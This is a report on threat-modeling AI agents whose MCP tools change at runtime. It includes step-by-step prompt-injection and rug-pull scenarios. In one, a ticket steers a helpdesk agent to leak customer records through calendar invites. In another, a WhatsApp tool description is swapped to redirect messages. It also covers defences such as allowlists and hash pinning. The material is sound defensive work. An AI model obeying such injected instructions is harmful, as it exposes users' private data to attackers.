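# Threat modeling AI agents whose tools and data sources are chosen at runtime

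## What a threat model assumes, and how agents acquire new tools

Threat modeling means working out in advance how somebody could misuse a system and what would stop them. The result, a threat model, is a structured account of these threats and defenses, along with the system's parts, data flows and likely attackers. Software teams usually write one for a system whose parts change only when the team releases a new version. An AI agent (a language model run in a loop that chooses and calls tools to carry out a task) often changes between releases. Its user can connect it to a new service, the company behind that service can change what it offers, and some agents look for tools themselves. A threat model written last month may therefore no longer match the system.

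There are broadly three ways to handle changes to an agent's tools: keeping the set of tools fixed and approving every change to it, building limits that hold whatever tools the agent has, or repeating the assessment at each change. How well each works depends on how the agent acquires tools and who finds out when one changes.

### What a threat model contains

Suppose a company builds a travel assistant with two tools, one that returns the weather for a city and one that reads the user's calendar. The threat model starts with a list of components: the application, the language model, the weather service and the calendar. It then traces the data flows. The assistant sends city names to the weather service and receives forecasts. It also reads calendar entries and shows them to the user.

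The assessor next identifies the trust boundaries, the lines between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, where data or commands need checking. One obvious boundary is between the application and the weather company's machines. Another, less obvious, is within the calendar, because the user wrote some of the entries and outsiders added others by sending invitations. Anyone who can send an invitation is therefore a likely attacker, and the threat is that text in an invitation gets the assistant to disclose other appointments. The controls are the measures that prevent this. Here, the weather tool accepts only names from a fixed list of cities, and the assistant has no tool for sending messages, so the outsider cannot get the appointments out. The system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put data into it, take data out of it or make it act.

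The lack of a message tool acts as a control, but nobody built it, and it holds only as long as the list of components is complete. If somebody gives the assistant an email tool, the conclusion about the calendar becomes false, even though every line about the weather service is still correct. A validity condition is a stated fact about the system that must stay true for an assessment's conclusions to hold. Assessors can easily leave out the condition "The assistant has these two tools and no others" because it is plainly true on the day of the assessment.

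### How a tool reaches the model

If the travel assistant's developers wrote both tools into the application, the list of tools would change only when they released a new version. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the list can change without a new release. MCP is an open standard for connecting agent applications to servers that offer tools and data. The application learns at runtime which tools exist, which engineers call dynamic tool discovery. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published MCP in November 2024 and gave it to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic now counts more than 10,000 MCP connectors for Claude, according to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*, which adds that no independent party has verified the figure.

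Three programs take part in a connection. The host is the application in which the user works. For each server the host runs a client, a component that handles the messages to and from that one server. An MCP server is a program, local or remote, that lists tools and data sources for an agent and runs the calls. The specification, on the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, takes a weather tool as its example, and the exchange goes like this:

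1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns its tool definitions. A tool definition is the name, description and input schema that tell the model what a tool does and how to call it. In the example the name is `get_weather`, the description is "Get current weather information for a location", and the schema requires one piece of text, the location.
3. The host places the definitions in the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The user's request is there too, and so are the definitions from any other connected server.
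4. The model picks a tool and produces the arguments, here the location New York.
5. The client sends a `tools/call` request with that name and those arguments. The host may ask the user to confirm first.
6. The server runs the call and returns a result, in this case a short text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies.
7. The host adds the result to the context. The model then answers the user or calls another tool, and the loop goes round again.

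All the tools available to the agent in one session, whatever servers they come from, make up its toolset.

A tool's definition contains no fingerprint of the code behind it, so an operator can replace the program that answers `get_weather` without changing the definition. The call carries the tool's name, the arguments and some data about the client, but no reference to the definition. If the operator has just rewritten the tool, the model may therefore choose it based on the old description and get an answer from the new version. Tool results can also include links to further data sources, which under the specification need not appear in the server's list of resources. An assessor who asks a server for everything it offers may therefore still get an incomplete inventory.

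The Model Context Protocol specification recommends human approval of tool calls but does not require it. A person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, and applications should show which tools they expose and ask for confirmation. Standards of this type use "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements. The protocol also leaves the design of the user interface to each application. Its official site uses the same wording.

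### Prompt injection, tool poisoning and rug pulls

During the exchange, the model receives outside text with the tool definitions and again with each result. Language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, email or calendar event. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) acknowledged this in a post on tool annotations, which are hints a server can attach about a tool's behaviour.

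Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In a harmless case, the description of a calendar invitation might end with a request to answer in rhyme. When the user asks about tomorrow's schedule, the travel assistant reads the invitation and answers in rhyme.

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool definition, which the model reads before it makes any call. For example, the description of `get_weather` might also tell the assistant to always mention how lovely Lisbon is in spring. A user who asks about trains to Leeds may then hear about Lisbon, even though the assistant never called the weather tool. An assessor who reviews only the agent's calls would miss the injection.

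A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool after someone has approved it. For example, the weather tool's operator could add the sentence about Lisbon to its description after the user approves it. The operator could instead leave the description alone and change the code so that each forecast includes an instruction to recommend Lisbon hotels. A client that compared the new definition with the approved one would catch the added sentence but not the changed code.

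### How the toolset changes after an assessment

There are five common ways an agent ends up with tools or data that the assessor never saw. They differ mainly in who decides to add them.

| What happens | Who decides | Who hears of it | Release or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody connects a server | The user, or an administrator on behalf of all users | Whoever makes the connection | The client's approval step, plus any check the organisation adds |
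| A server's operator adds or rewrites a tool | The operator | Clients that fetch the list again or have asked for notices; users only if the client shows them | The operator's own release; on the agent's side, only what the client or organisation adds |
| The agent searches a catalogue and loads a tool or skill | The model, within what the catalogue holds | The host application | Any review on entry to the catalogue; usually no new one at loading |
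| A web page registers tools with a visiting agent | The site's author | The browser and the agent | The site's own release, if it has one |
| A connected data source carries new content | Anyone who can write to the source | Usually nobody | None as a rule |

Connecting a server is the only one of these events that clearly involves a decision by a person on the agent's side, and that person usually approves the server as a whole. According to the March post on annotations, most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust and draw no further distinctions. In organisations, the person who decides may not be the one who uses the tool. Diario TI describes a form of central authorisation in which an administrator approves a server once for every user. This means a single approval can cover tools the server's operator has not yet written.

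Skills, the newest thing that servers deliver, show how fast an operator's change can reach users. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Until recently, users installed skills as files. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced on 24 November that servers can publish skills alongside their tools, as a public beta. The feature is on by default in Claude's Pro, Max and Ultra plans, but an administrator has to enable it on the Team plan. In *Skills over MCP*, Yahhi (2026), a developer who moved two of his own servers to the new system, reports that a new deployment now updates the skill for everyone within five minutes. He considers this a benefit, and it is one when the operator is honest. The copy on his own machine dated from October and lacked two rules he had since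 added.

A dishonest operator, or someone who had broken into an honest operator's server, could use the same five minutes. As a safeguard, each skill comes with a manifest that lists the size and SHA-256 checksum (a short fingerprint that changes if the content does) of every file. Cornelißen (2026), in *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit*, explains that an approval applies only to that exact manifest. If the client keeps the approved manifest and checks files against it, it will notice a rewritten skill, which is the idea behind pinning. If it instead checks files only against the manifest the server currently publishes, it will detect damage in transit but miss a rewrite, because the operator can replace the file and the manifest together. Yahhi says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, verifies the checksum before it puts the skill's text into the chat, but doesn't say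 whether users have to approve an updated skill again. Diario TI points out that Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how anyone reviews these instructions.

Some agents search a catalogue for tools and load each definition only when they need it, because definitions take up room in the model's context. Anthropic claims that this can cut context use by more than 85% in setups with several servers. But an assessor can't predict which tools the agent will use together on a given day, even if the catalogue is closed and every tool in it can be listed. If outsiders can add entries, the assessor can't list all the possible tools either.

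WebMCP is a proposed browser interface that lets a web page register its own functions as tools for a visiting agent. A flight-booking site might offer one tool for searching and another for choosing a seat. The agent's toolset then depends on which pages it opens, since each page can add whatever tools its author has put there.

New content in a data source is easy to forget because it involves no new tool. The travel assistant's calendar tool may be unchanged since Monday, but on Tuesday it returns an invitation from a stranger. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack using a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's machine. The project's March post calls the code tool the linchpin of that chain and says the danger would have been the same if the tool had been built into the host. Even a strictly enforced list of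 approved tools does not determine what those tools will read.

### What the revision of July 2026 changed

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is dated 28 July 2026. The project presented it mainly as a change for reliability and scale (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol became "stateless": each request carries what the server needs to answer it, so the server no longer has to remember a session. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version. The project's running list of changes since July contains only small items, none of which concerns tool lists. Three of the July changes are relevant to threat models.

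**Tool lists no longer vary per connection.** Under the earlier rules, a server could show different tools in different sessions or add tools mid-session. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that ended this, gives the example of a database server whose `query` and `list_tables` tools appeared only after the model called `connect_database`. The July revision forbids this. The server must now list all three tools from the start, and `query` and `list_tables` take a connection identifier that `connect_database` returns. A list may still change over time, for instance when the operator deploys a new version, and it may differ with the requester's permissions.

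This is an improvement for assessors, because under the old rules a tool could stay hidden if they never made the call that revealed it. Now one complete listing shows what every connection with the same credentials should see at that moment. An assessor who logs in as an administrator may still get a different list from an ordinary user.

Alexander's own reason was efficiency. An agent that starts many subagents had to fetch every server's list again for each of them, because any list might depend on the session. He also reports a survey in which a language model classified 1,000 randomly chosen open-source server repositories. It found no reference to session identifiers in the application code of 90.0% of them, and only 2.5% kept application state by session. This suggests that most servers could move to the new version without much trouble, but it does not show how many used to change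 their tool lists mid-session.

The new rule applies only to servers that use the new version, and other servers can stay on the old one. Both of Yahhi's servers were still on the old version in November. Between the 1st and the 26th, each received about 2,000 requests to the new version's discovery method and rejected all of them. Two servers are too few to generalize from, but an assessor should check which version a server uses before relying on the July rules.

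**Results carry a freshness time.** Servers must now attach a number called `ttlMs` to each tool list, the number of milliseconds for which a client may reuse the list without asking again. By the formula on the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) page, a list counts as fresh while

now < t_received + ttlMs

where t_received is the time at which the client received it. A value of 300,000 gives five minutes. It would be a mistake to read this as a promise that the tools will stay the same for five minutes. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, the proposal that introduced the number, calls it "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee", and servers may change their tools before it runs out. Clients for their part may disregard it. The official Python library sends a value of zero unless the developer chooses another, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* page,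 and a list with that value is stale on arrival.

When an assessor records a toolset, a long list arrives in pages, each with its own freshness time, and the protocol does not guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other. If the operator changes the list between two requests, the record may contain gaps or duplicates. The specification recommends that clients needing a consistent snapshot fetch the whole list again from the beginning.

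**Clients opt in to change notices.** A client that wants to hear of changes sooner has to open a subscription that covers tool lists. A server that has declared support for these notices should then send one whenever the list changes, and the client treats its stored copy as out of date even if freshness time remains. The notice does not describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare the two versions to find out what is different. Sending notices is again a "should", so an operator who had slipped something harmful into a definition could choose not to send one. A change to a tool's code alone does not alter the list, so it does not call for a notice.

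Some clients have ignored notices that did arrive. In the Cursor forum thread *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user of the coding agent describes a test server that starts with one tool. When the agent calls that tool, the server sends a notice and adds a second tool. Cursor's command-line version did not pick up the second tool until the user restarted the session, and the user reports the same behaviour in Claude Code. These are one user's findings under the older revision, and the makers may have fixed the problem since. Another participant said that the specification at the time did not require clients to fetch the list again. The July text now recommends it.

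The people in the thread found the lapse a nuisance because it delayed their new tools. For security, it has both benefits and risks. A client that ignores notices keeps showing the model the definitions from the start of the session, which may well be the ones somebody approved. But the calls still go to whatever code the server now runs, and the next restart loads all the changed definitions at once.

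## How one added tool can invalidate an assessment: a worked example

Suppose a company gives its support staff a helpdesk assistant. An employee asks it to go through the new tickets, and it collects what the employee needs to answer them. The employee then writes the replies in a separate program. The assistant has three tools:

- `read_tickets` returns the text of incoming tickets. Anybody with a customer account can file one.
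- `search_customers` looks up names, addresses and payment histories in the company's records.
- `write_note` adds an internal note to a ticket, which only staff can see.

The assessor assumes that an attacker will put a prompt injection in a ticket and that the model will sometimes follow it. The ticket might tell the assistant to look up another customer. The assistant can do this and then copy the record into a note or show it to the employee, but the attacker sees neither. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that data can also leak when a tool loads an image or offers a link to click, because the web address can carry the stolen text. The assessor therefore confirms that notes and answers appear as plain text, without images or links, and correctly concludes that an attacker could still cause a misleading note but has no way to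 steal data.

A week later, an employee connects a calendar server to avoid booking callbacks by hand. For simplicity, the server in this example has only one tool, `create_event`, which takes a title, a time, a description and the guests' email addresses. Real calendar servers have similar tools. The one in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* accepts a free-text description and a list of attendees, and the service emails all attendees by default. The one in Microsoft's *Work IQ Calendar reference (preview)* requires attendee addresses and accepts body text.

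### The route that now exists

With the calendar connected, an attacker can steal a customer's record as follows:

1. The attacker files a ticket about a billing problem. Further down, the ticket asks the assistant to look up a certain customer and book a call with a "billing specialist", whose email address belongs to the attacker. It adds that the customer's details should go in the description so that the specialist has them to hand.
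2. An employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's tickets.
3. The assistant calls `read_tickets`, which brings the attacker's text into the model's context.
4. The model follows the text and calls `search_customers`, which returns the record.
5. The model calls `create_event` with the attacker as guest and the record as description.
6. The calendar service emails the invitation, and the attacker reads the record in it.

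The three original tools have the same definitions, code and permissions as on the day of the assessment, so comparing them with the approved versions would show no changes. The calendar server is also legitimate, with no tool poisoning or rug pull. In *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a malicious weather server got an assistant to fetch and leak banking data. Here, the attacker needs only a customer account and an ordinary calendar.

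The host may ask the employee to confirm the booking. But the employee connected the calendar to book callbacks with outside guests, and will see the record only by reading the whole description. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes similar chains, such as a file reader followed by an email sender. Each operation looks legitimate, and only the overall flow of data reveals the theft.

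The attack won't work every time. Willison notes that models do not behave identically on every run, and he claims only "a very good chance" that one will obey such an instruction. But an attacker who fails can file another ticket. The assessor concluded that no route for theft existed, not merely that theft was unlikely, so the conclusion is now false even though the attack can fail.

The employee understandably didn't notice. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system, all for everyday work. An attacker who places text in any one of these systems can then extract data from all of them. Developers may weigh this risk when they enable a tool, but other users may not realise that they are enlarging the attack surface.

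### Three flags for each tool

Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta". Its three ingredients are private data that the agent can read, content from sources nobody has vetted, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch private data and send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. The helpdesk assistant's safety also depended on having no such channel, and the employee then added one.

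The trifecta can serve as a simple test. Each tool gets three yes/no flags, one for each ingredient:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_tickets` | No | Yes | No |
| `search_customers` | Yes | No | No |
| `write_note` | No | No | No |
| **Original toolset** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |
| `create_event` | No | No | Yes |
| **Toolset with calendar** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

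A toolset has a flag if at least one of its tools has it, and it counts as safe here if it lacks at least one of the three flags. The original toolset is safe because nothing in it can send data out. The calendar tool alone is also safe because it reads neither private data nor untrusted text. Together they are unsafe because they have all three flags. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the original toolset is (1, 1, 0) and the calendar is (0, 0, 1). Their union takes the larger value in each position, which gives (1, 1, 1).

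Approving two toolsets separately does not show that they are safe together. A security team might approve the helpdesk toolset on Monday and the calendar for the sales department on Tuesday, and be right both times. If the company then lets staff combine anything on its approved list, it is treating every combination as safe, though the team has checked only two. To justify that, the team would have to test the whole list as one toolset, and a long list of useful business tools will probably contain all three flags.

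*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) makes the same point mathematically. Spera models a system as a set of capabilities with rules such as "u₁ and u₂ together give f", where f is something forbidden. A set is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to anything forbidden. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but {u₁, u₂} is not. Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied attacks through combined capabilities for decades. He works for the company Minerva CQ and declares a provisional patent on the method, but the proof is short enough for readers to check.

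Two more of Spera's results are useful to an assessor. First, every subset of a safe set is safe, so removing a tool can't open a route for data theft in this model. (It could in a real system if the tool was itself a safeguard, such as a filter.) Second, a finite list of minimal unsafe sets marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. A set is minimal if removing any one member makes it safe. For the helpdesk, the only set on the list is `read_tickets`, `search_customers` and `create_event`. The note tool plays no part in the theft. Spera also claims that it is computationally hard to decide whether a given set belongs on the list. This looks like a mistake, because his own fast algorithm can decide it by testing the set once in full and once with each member left out. The full list may still be very long.

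A single server can have several flags. The calendar server that Microsoft describes can list the user's events, which are private and may include invitations written by outsiders. It can also invite guests, so it has all three flags before anyone connects anything else. Willison gives a similar example from GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues filed by strangers, read private code and publish the result in a pull request (a proposed change to a code project). Reviewing one server at a time would catch both cases, but not the single-tool calendar in the helpdesk example.

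The Model Context Protocol maintainers drew the same conclusion in their March post on tool annotations. They wrote that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so "the risk profile is a property of the session, not of any single server". Their example is a tool called `search_emails`, which is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. They also quoted a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed that tools carry three flags much like those in the table, and that the host application block the combination of all three.

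MCP's existing annotations are a poor substitute. The four behavioural hints cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. These hints make `create_event` look fairly mild, since it adds an event and destroys nothing. The outside-world hint can apply both to a tool that reads strangers' web pages and to one that sends strangers email, so it does not distinguish tools that bring in untrusted content from tools that can send data out. No hint covers private data. And since a server's operator can lie about its tools, someone else has to set the flags if a decision depends on them.

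### How many combinations need checking

If tools can be dangerous in combination, an assessor may worry about the number of combinations. A set of n tools contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which grows quickly:

| Tools | Pairs | Groups of three | Flags to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 30 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 300 |

The pair count overstates the work because reviewers don't have to examine each pair. They answer three questions about each tool, then read down the columns to assess the whole toolset. A 101st tool would create 100 new pairs but require only three more answers. One check of the full toolset is enough, since every subset of a safe set is also safe. Most tools may also have no relevant capability. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) confirmed at least one of three risk-related capabilities in 8.7% of the MCP tools it covered. At that rate, about nine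 tools in a hundred would have a relevant capability, and they form 36 pairs.

The count is also misleading in a more dangerous way. The helpdesk theft requires three tools (tickets, customer records and the calendar), and no two of them are enough. With only tickets and customer records, the attacker can't send the data out. With only tickets and the calendar, there is no private data to steal. With only customer records and the calendar, the attacker can't give the agent instructions. An assessor who tested all six pairs among the four tools would pass them all.

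*Trivial Trojans* goes further than the pair count and claims that each new server "exponentially expands the attack surface". The number of possible toolsets does grow exponentially, because each added tool doubles it. But an agent has only one toolset in a given session, so that number doesn't measure how exposed the agent is or how long a review takes.

The flag test is quick because it checks only for data theft. A tool that deletes records or issues refunds needs other checks. The test also works only if the flags are set correctly. For example, the table lists `read_tickets` as "no" for private data, although customers often put personal details in tickets. If that flag were "yes", the ticket tool and the calendar would be unsafe together even without the customer records.

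The test also gives false alarms, since it flags a toolset as unsafe even if the model would ignore every injected instruction. No general test can predict what an agent will actually do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves this with an agent that runs some harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe requires knowing whether the harmless program finishes, and no algorithm can determine this for all programs. Limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle, but the general problem is still too hard to solve in practice. The paper also finds that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group.

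These results concern agents that can run arbitrary code. The original helpdesk assistant can't, and an assessor who knows that none of its tools can reach an outsider doesn't need to predict the model's behaviour. If an employee gave it a tool for running code with internet access, the assessor could no longer rely on that limit.

### Measuring the attack surface before and after

Security researchers have an older method for comparing two versions of a system. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, described a metric that Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, later published in a software engineering journal. It counts three kinds of resources that an attacker can use:

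- **Methods** are the functions through which data enters or leaves the system, either directly or by way of other functions.
- **Channels** are the means of connecting to the system, such as a network socket.
- **Untrusted data items** are stored things, such as files, through which an attacker can pass data to the system or get data from it indirectly.

A plain count would treat a function with full control of the machine like one with hardly any rights. Each resource therefore has a weight, which is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a method, the damage potential depends on its privileges. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on its type. The effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first obtain. The attack surface is then a triple of sums:

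⟨ Σ weights of methods, Σ weights of channels, Σ weights of data items ⟩

We can apply this to the helpdesk by treating each tool as a method. Ticket text can reach the other tools through the model, so they all count as entry points. The assessor has to assign the scores. Suppose `search_customers` has a damage potential of 4 because it opens every customer's record, and every other resource has 2. The effort is 2 for all of them because the attacker needs a customer account. `search_customers` then has a weight of 4/2 = 2, and each other resource has a weight of 2/2 = 1.

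For comparison, the last column below shows what changes if the employee adds a tool that reads customers' chat messages, in effect a second inbox, instead of connecting a calendar.

| | Original | With calendar | With chat inbox instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Channels | Ticket form: 1 | Plus calendar connection: 2 | Plus chat connection: 2 |
| Untrusted data items | Stored tickets: 1 | Plus calendar events: 2 | Plus stored chats: 2 |
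| All three trifecta flags | No | Yes | No |

Adding either the chat inbox or the calendar increases the attack surface from ⟨4, 1, 1⟩ to ⟨5, 2, 2⟩. The chat inbox gives attackers another place to put instructions but no way to get data out, whereas the calendar makes theft possible. The metric can't distinguish them because it is a sum, so a tool adds the same amount whatever else is connected. Different scores would change the totals, but a tool's contribution still wouldn't depend on the other tools.

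Manadhata and colleagues designed the metric to compare similar systems and tried it on pairs of email and file-transfer servers, so it would be unfair to blame the metric for this. They stated that a large attack surface doesn't imply many vulnerabilities, and they expected the metric to be used alongside others. A higher score is a good reason to reassess an agent, but a small rise is not evidence that the old conclusions still hold.

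### The problem stated exactly

A configuration is everything about a running system that matters to the assessor's conclusion. For the helpdesk, it includes the toolset, each tool's code, the people who can write to each data source, and how the application displays text. An assessment is a claim that no configuration in a set S has a route for data theft. The claim applies to the live system as long as its configuration is in S.

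The helpdesk assessor examined three tools under certain conditions, so S contained the configurations with no tools beyond those three, under the same conditions. When the employee connected the calendar, the system left S. The original claim about S is still true, but it no longer describes the system in use. Adding the chat inbox would also have taken the system out of S, even though it opened no route for theft. So a system with an outdated assessment may still be safe, but somebody has to check it to find out.

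The three ways of handling changes to an agent's tools are to keep the system in S, extend the claim to a larger set, or redo the analysis when the system leaves S. This framing is the report's own.

To keep the system in S, the company could stop employees from connecting servers themselves. An assessor would have to review a request for the calendar together with the three existing tools, because the calendar would pass if reviewed alone.

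To cover a larger set of tools, the company could have the application enforce a limit on every tool, such as blocking all data from leaving the company once the assistant has read a ticket. If the block holds for any tool, the employee can connect the calendar without invalidating the claim about data theft. However, the assistant can then no longer invite a customer to a callback after reading that customer's ticket.

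The application could redo the analysis at each change by detecting the new connection and repeating the flag test before the model can use the tool. It would find that the toolset now has all three flags and withhold the calendar until a person had decided what to do. This works only if someone or something notices the change in time, which is easy for a new connection but not for a change to the code behind an existing tool.

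## First view: keep the toolset fixed, and approve every change

An assessor can vouch only for what they examined. The helpdesk assessor's conclusion holds as long as the assistant has only its three original tools and nothing around them changes. The simplest way to keep an assessment valid is therefore to block everything the assessor hasn't examined and examine each addition before it runs.

With a fixed list, nobody has to foresee what an unknown tool might do. The flag test doesn't look for tools that issue refunds, but a fixed list would block any that aren't on it. Enforcing the list also requires no judgement about how a model will behave, since a program only has to compare what is running with what somebody approved. Blocking a harmless tool wastes some of an employee's time, while admitting a harmful one could expose every customer's record.

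Other software already works this way. Package managers, which fetch the components an application depends on, record a hash of each component and reject any copy whose hash doesn't match. Phones prompt the user for permission again when an app update declares new capabilities. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) draws this comparison and points out that MCP users in effect consent to a tool's name, which a server can keep while changing everything else.

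### What the NSA recommends

The US National Security Agency (NSA) supports much of this approach in its information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026). The agency says that even when an application has an approval process, a change to a trusted server "often can be made without approval". Users may not know about the change, and a service that was harmless when they approved it could later reach sensitive resources without review. The NSA gives no figures, so "often" is its own judgement.

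The NSA advises caution with dynamic tool discovery unless the system can verify where a tool comes from or check its authorization. For private data, it says organisations should always prefer a local server to reduce the risk of leaks. A local server also makes it easier to keep a toolset fixed, since the company can stay on the version it reviewed. But the server's code then runs on the company's own machines. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* warned in 2025 that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar applications ran local servers without a sandbox by default, giving the servers access to the user's files and credentials. The agency therefore also recommends sandboxing.

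The NSA also wants organisations to offer servers through an internal registry and to keep an inventory of every agent and tool, with its version, patch history and known security concerns. Organisations should regularly scan their networks for servers installed outside this process. Because MCP servers may change their network ports, the agency suggests comparing each scan with the last one.

### A tool that changed after approval

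The NSA's examples include an attack that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). It worked like this:

1. A user has connected an agent to a trustworthy WhatsApp server, which can read and send messages. The user then connects a second server with one tool, `get_fact_of_the_day`. Its description promises a random fact, and the user approves it.
2. When the second server starts for the second time, it lists the same tool with a different description. The new text tells the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and to include the user's message history.
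3. The application loads the new description without telling the user that it has changed.
4. The user asks the agent to send a message. The confirmation box seems to show a short greeting, because the stolen text lies far to the right, beyond the visible part of the line.

The NSA says the switch happens after the server's "second usage", but Invariant Labs describes the trigger as the second launch. The attack works even if the agent never calls the fact tool. Running the malicious server in a sandbox wouldn't stop it, because the agent sends the data through the legitimate WhatsApp server.

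This demonstration shows that approving a tool once gives little protection if the application accepts later changes. An application that compared the new description with the approved one would have stopped the attack before the model read the new description. Because the demonstration came from a company that sells security products, it doesn't show how common such attacks are.

Invariant Labs ran a second experiment in which the attacker had no server and just sent the user a WhatsApp message containing the instructions. The researchers found this harder, but still got the agent to leak the user's contacts. Every tool was exactly as the user had approved it, so comparing descriptions would not have detected the attack.

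### Allowlists and private registries

An allowlist names the servers or tools that may run and blocks everything else. A private registry is a company's own catalogue of servers that have passed its review. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes how a server would get into one:

1. Reviewers examine the server's code and list the components it depends on.
2. They scan it for malware and exposed passwords, and check its licence and how it handles data.
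3. If it passes, they admit that exact version to the registry.
4. The company blocks direct installation from public sources.
5. Every update goes through the whole process again before anyone can use it.

A public catalogue can't replace this review. Publishers only had to prove that they owned a code repository or web domain to list a server in the official MCP registry, according to the same paper. Registries that do review code have no standard process for it, as the security company Trail of Bits noted in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025).

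The company also has to decide whether to approve a server or its individual tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* found that almost all host applications enabled new tools automatically when a server added them. If a code-hosting server gained a `delete_repository` tool in an update, agents would get it without anyone's approval. Some registries let administrators choose this behaviour. JFrog's *Configure and Enable Pre-built MCP Servers* describes an "Allow all tools" setting that covers current tools and any added in future updates, though JFrog recommends selecting tools by hand.

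Fixed lists can make agents less useful, and how much depends on how predictable the work is. Helpdesk staff do much the same tasks every day, so a short list may cover nearly all of those tasks. A researcher who needs a new database each week would lose much more. Fixed lists are therefore easiest to justify for agents with a narrow job, which are also the easiest to assess.

A fixed toolset hinders employees more when the agent fails without explanation. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends that when an agent tries to use an unapproved tool, the system should return a clear "tool unavailable" response, tell the user and start a review. The employee then at least knows which tool to ask for.

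### Pinning a definition

Pinning means recording the exact approved version of a tool or its definition and refusing anything that differs. For a tool definition, it works as follows:

1. The client collects everything in the definition that the model will read, including the name, the description, the input schema and the descriptions of individual parameters.
2. It writes this data in a standard form. The same JSON data can have its fields in a different order or different spacing, which would change the hash even though the meaning is the same. A published standard, RFC 8785, removes such differences.
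3. It computes a hash of the result.
4. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the hash, the server's identity and the full text.
5. Each time the server sends its tool list, the client repeats the first three steps and compares the new hash with the stored one.
6. If they match, the model gets the tool. If they differ, the client withholds the tool and shows the user what has changed.

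In symbols, with C for the standard form and H for the hash function, the client accepts a new definition d′ in place of the approved definition d only if

H(C(d′)) = H(C(d))

If the operator of `get_weather` moves the description ahead of the name, C gives the same text and the hashes match, but adding the sentence about Lisbon changes the hash. *Axient* (2026), which uses this method for financial software, states that a change to any covered field changes the hash unless somebody finds two different inputs with the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with a modern hash function.

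The client needs the old description's full text as well as its hash, because with the hash alone it could tell the user that the description had changed but not how. It also needs the server's identity because two servers can use the same tool name. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment* warns that a malicious server could register its own `read_file` and receive calls that the agent meant for the host's built-in tool.

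The approval screen must also show the user what the model will read. Attackers can hide text with special characters, and a user who approves a description containing a hidden instruction also pins that instruction. Trail of Bits addresses one such method, terminal control codes, by replacing the invisible escape character with the letters "ESC".

### Signed and versioned definitions

A hash shows whether a definition has changed, but not who wrote it. An attacker can copy the name and description of a well-known tool and offer the copy to new users, who have no earlier hash to compare it with. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that each provider sign its definitions with a private key, so that clients can check the signature with the matching public key.

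Under ETDI, which stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, each definition also has a version number. The client first checks the signature and rejects the tool if it is invalid. What happens next depends on what the user has approved before:

| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A tool it has never seen | Asks the user to approve it |
| The approved version with the same hash | Accepts it |
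| The approved version number with a different hash | Reports tampering and asks again |
| A newer version | Asks the user to approve the new version |
| An older version | Logs a warning and follows local policy |

Clients should normally refuse older versions of a tool definition. An old version still has a valid signature, so an attacker who controls the server could bring back one with a known weakness.

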